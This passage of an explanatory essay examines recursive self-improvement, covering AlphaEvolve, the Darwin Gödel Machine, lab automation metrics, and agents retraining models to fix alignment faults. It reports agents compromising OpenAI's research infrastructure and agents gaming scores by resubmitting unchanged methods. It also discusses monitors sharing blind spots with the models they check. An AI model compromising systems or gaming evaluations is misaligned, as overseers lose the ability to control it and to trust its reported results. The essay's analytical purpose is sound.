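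But the scaffold can't edit anything without the network. Lenat blamed EURISKO's failure to rewrite its control loop on its inadequate knowledge of programming. A language model has that knowledge, stored in weights that neither it nor anyone else can fully read. If the network and scaffold count as one system, that system does modify itself, and its opaque part makes this possible. This seriously weakens the old claim about whole architectures, since an opaque network can be very useful for self-modification as long as some other part of the system is readable.

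Readable code was also of limited help in predicting whether a change would work. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code properly, although a capable model had written every change in ordinary Python. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another, and that different versions of the same feature can perform very differently. An engineer can tell exactly what a new tool does by reading its code, but whether the tool helps depends on how the network responds to it. The system therefore had to test its agents, which cost about $350 for each agent run on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

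## Language models that help to build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model's weights, but AI companies regularly train new models, and their current models write much of the code. A basic program that defines and trains a language model fits in a few hundred lines of Python, but it can produce billions of weights. Companies use much longer programs, but people and language models can still read, edit and test them, so they can improve the code and train a new network without editing the old one's weights. Chalmers expected this kind of improvement from human engineers.

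### From an idea to a new network

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a classification by Epoch AI. An invented project might go through them like this:

1. **Decide.** A researcher suspects that the model wastes training time on near-identical web pages, and gets some computing time to find out.
2. **Design.** The researcher and a coding agent plan a filter and a fair test of it.
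3. **Build.** The agent writes the filter and prepares two sets of training data, one filtered and one not.
4. **Run.** The agent trains a small model on each set and watches for crashes.
5. **Analyse.** They compare the two models and check that the filter hasn't removed anything useful, such as contracts that share standard clauses.
6. **Communicate.** The researcher reports the result, and the team decides whether to use the filter in the next full-sized training run.

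If that run starts from random weights, nobody has to find out what the duplicates did to the old model.

OpenAI reports that between January and August 2026 its researchers used agents more in every phase of their work, notably for technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

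On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the restriction mostly shifted research to them. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

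### A faster kernel for training Gemini

The clearest public example of a model speeding up the training of its own family comes from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an evolutionary algorithm in which two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, write the mutations:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
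2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
3. One of the models proposes replacements for particular passages of code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program. Quick tests can eliminate bad candidates before the slower ones begin.
5. It adds promising programs to the database and goes back to step 2.

In tests on a matrix problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it always started from the same program or used only a small model, so both the evolutionary search and the more capable model contributed to its results.

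Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel that multiplied matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip. Kernels like this one divide large matrices into tiles, and the size of the tiles affects how often the chip has to fetch numbers from memory, but doesn't change the product. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 requires reading about 20 million numbers with tiles of 100 by 100, but only 10 million with tiles of 200 by 200, provided the tiles fit in the chip's fast memory.

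The best tile size depends on the matrix shapes, the chip and the compiler. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users, scored candidate rules on half of the shapes and saved the other half for a final test. AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling, so a bad rule could slow the multiplication but couldn't change its mathematical result.

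The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 23% more work per second, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also replaced months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the engineering had taken weeks. The time saved may matter more than the 1%, because the engineers can work on something else.

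The improved kernel was part of Gemini's learning procedure, so this was a small step towards recursive self-improvement. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months. Faster training doesn't make the next Gemini better at writing kernels unless Google uses the saved time to train a better model.

Another AlphaEvolve program helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Its rule is a few lines of arithmetic that engineers can read, even though the neural network that wrote it is opaque.

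AlphaEvolve also made a widely used attention kernel 32% faster by changing instructions that a compiler had generated for debugging, which are hard for people to edit. Novikov and colleagues tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

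AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic score, and setting one up still takes work. Researchers at Google used it to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test errors between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers had to design the environment, run a small search, find out why results on reserved data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, fix the problem, run a larger search and then fix new computing bottlenecks.

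### What Anthropic measured

AlphaEvolve improves one well-defined program at a time. Anthropic's figures cover much more of the work, but the company produced them itself, often with Claude as the judge. Most come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last row comes from its R&D Automation Index (September 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
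| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The first row counts lines of code that Anthropic merged into production and could attribute to Claude. Automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20%. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Counting lines measures only quantity, and a long program can be worse than a short one.

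For the second row, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The rise from 3 to 52 is a good comparison between models because they all had the same task. Anthropic points out that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't measure real-world training speed-ups. In Google's production code, which experts had already optimised, a faster kernel saved only 1% of training time.

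The fourth row is about judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The 64% in this row doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than the researchers, because these were all moments when the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the Claude comparing the answers preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

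The R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring how much of its own development a model handles, although Claude "leads" this work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that rated other models' work too highly could inflate the index without any change in the research. If that bias were the same every month, the rise would still be evidence of increasing automation, even if the 26% was too high.

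People were also producing code faster than they could review it. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

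By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who ran four agents for six hours would use three agent-workdays. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spent on a mistake would count the same as eight hours spent solving the problem.

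The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, according to an automated classifier. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

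### Retraining a model to correct its behaviour

Agents can also work on a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

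Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each test:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, less than the 40% from closing 40% on both. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

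For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

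Most of the methods changed the training data or objective, which did not require understanding individual weights. For disguised harmful requests, though, the agents used the partial knowledge they had of the network, combining further training with direct edits to an internal direction associated with refusing.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general measure. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the early Opus model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released version of Opus, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search used the same kind of audit to choose the best set, so the result is promising but limited evidence that a model can help to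 correct a stronger successor.

It also covers only faults that people already know how to test for. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have no test, and others may appear only when a model works for days. Measuring those would take many long runs, so work on correcting a model's behaviour could fall behind work on making it more capable. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

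### Evidence against a runaway acceleration

Agents can do more of the work without making research as a whole much faster. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. There may still have been a smaller speed-up, but it would be far less than the eightfold increase in code.

The two figures are compatible. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 60% + 5% = 65% of its original time, which makes it about 1.5 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.7 times faster. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its researchers, whose median estimate was that they produced four times as much output with a model as without one, but the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

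Independent tests also give some reason for caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the outcome fits the laboratories' own reports that models are better at carrying out research than at directing it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports rising success rates, and the disagreement may largely depend on which tasks are counted.

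Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In their basic model, this happens if

a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage by which progress in algorithms speeds up when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI.
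- b is the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient.
- c is the percentage by which progress in algorithms speeds up when AI capabilities rise by 1%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.7, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the annual percentage improvement by about 19%. If c were 1.6, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling would raise the annual percentage improvement by about 7%. A self-improving system can therefore slow down or speed up, depending on the strength of the loop. Even automating all the research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because new ideas might become harder to find.

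Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the strength of the real loop, using an index that combines many AI benchmarks. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and by a factor of 4 at 15%.

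They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies partly on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. The benefit per point also seems to be increasing. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but weak evidence about 2027.

### A process without a self-modifying agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described AI development in much this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that recursive improvement could be spread over a development process in which different systems proposed designs, prepared data, and trained and tested models, while people directed the work. This did not require an opaque agent that rewrote itself. The resulting systems could be very capable without helping to redesign themselves.

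AlphaEvolve fits this description well. Its language models, database and scoring program are separate, and a person decides what to improve. Gemini 2.0 didn't change when it wrote a better rule for the kernel. If Drexler is right, the old claim could be true of neural networks and still be of little use for predicting how fast AI will improve, because no network would need to modify itself.

The laboratories have departed in one respect from his picture, which had many specialised services. Anthropic uses versions of Claude to write code, review it and judge the results, and Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both as the researcher and as the monitor that looked for cheating. A blind spot in the model could affect several stages at once. Separate stages provide more protection if different systems or people are responsible for them.

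A stricter view is that this isn't self-modification, because a Claude model that helps to train a new one remains unchanged and still can't correct a mistake in its own weights. On this view, the laboratories have avoided the difficulty that the old claim describes without overcoming it.

Yampolskiy would still count a thorough replacement as recursive self-improvement. Whether replacement counts as self-modification depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. A laboratory, including its staff, code, models and computers, modifies itself when it replaces one model with another, but the individual model does not. The stricter view, that replacing a model is not self-modification, seems right about the model. It gives little reassurance about the pace of progress, however, because a series of fixed models can improve as quickly as one model that keeps changing.

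### The cost of training again

Retraining limits the pace of self-modification. A change to the training code may need another full training run before it takes effect, while an edit to a scaffold takes effect as soon as the new program runs.

Suppose a laboratory spends two months on research, three months training a model and one month testing it. If agents make the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from six months to 4.2. If they reduce the research time to zero, the cycle still takes four months. A 1% reduction in training time, like AlphaEvolve's, would shorten the three-month run by less than a day.

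Laboratories can reduce the delay by designing the next model while the current one trains, and by testing most ideas on small models first. They can also improve a finished model without starting again, as Chen and colleagues did with 30-minute training runs. But small experiments may not predict results at full size. In an earlier Anthropic project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

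Experiments need computing power as well. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week and its agents propose 1,000, most of the proposals have to wait. More proposals won't help much unless the agents also get better at choosing among them, which is the part of research where people still have an advantage.

Better algorithms can shorten training itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they reduced the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. However, laboratories often use such savings to train more capable models, so the largest training runs may not get shorter. Progress in algorithms has also historically depended on growing amounts of computing power, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever build their successors without people, the pace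 will depend entirely on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it.
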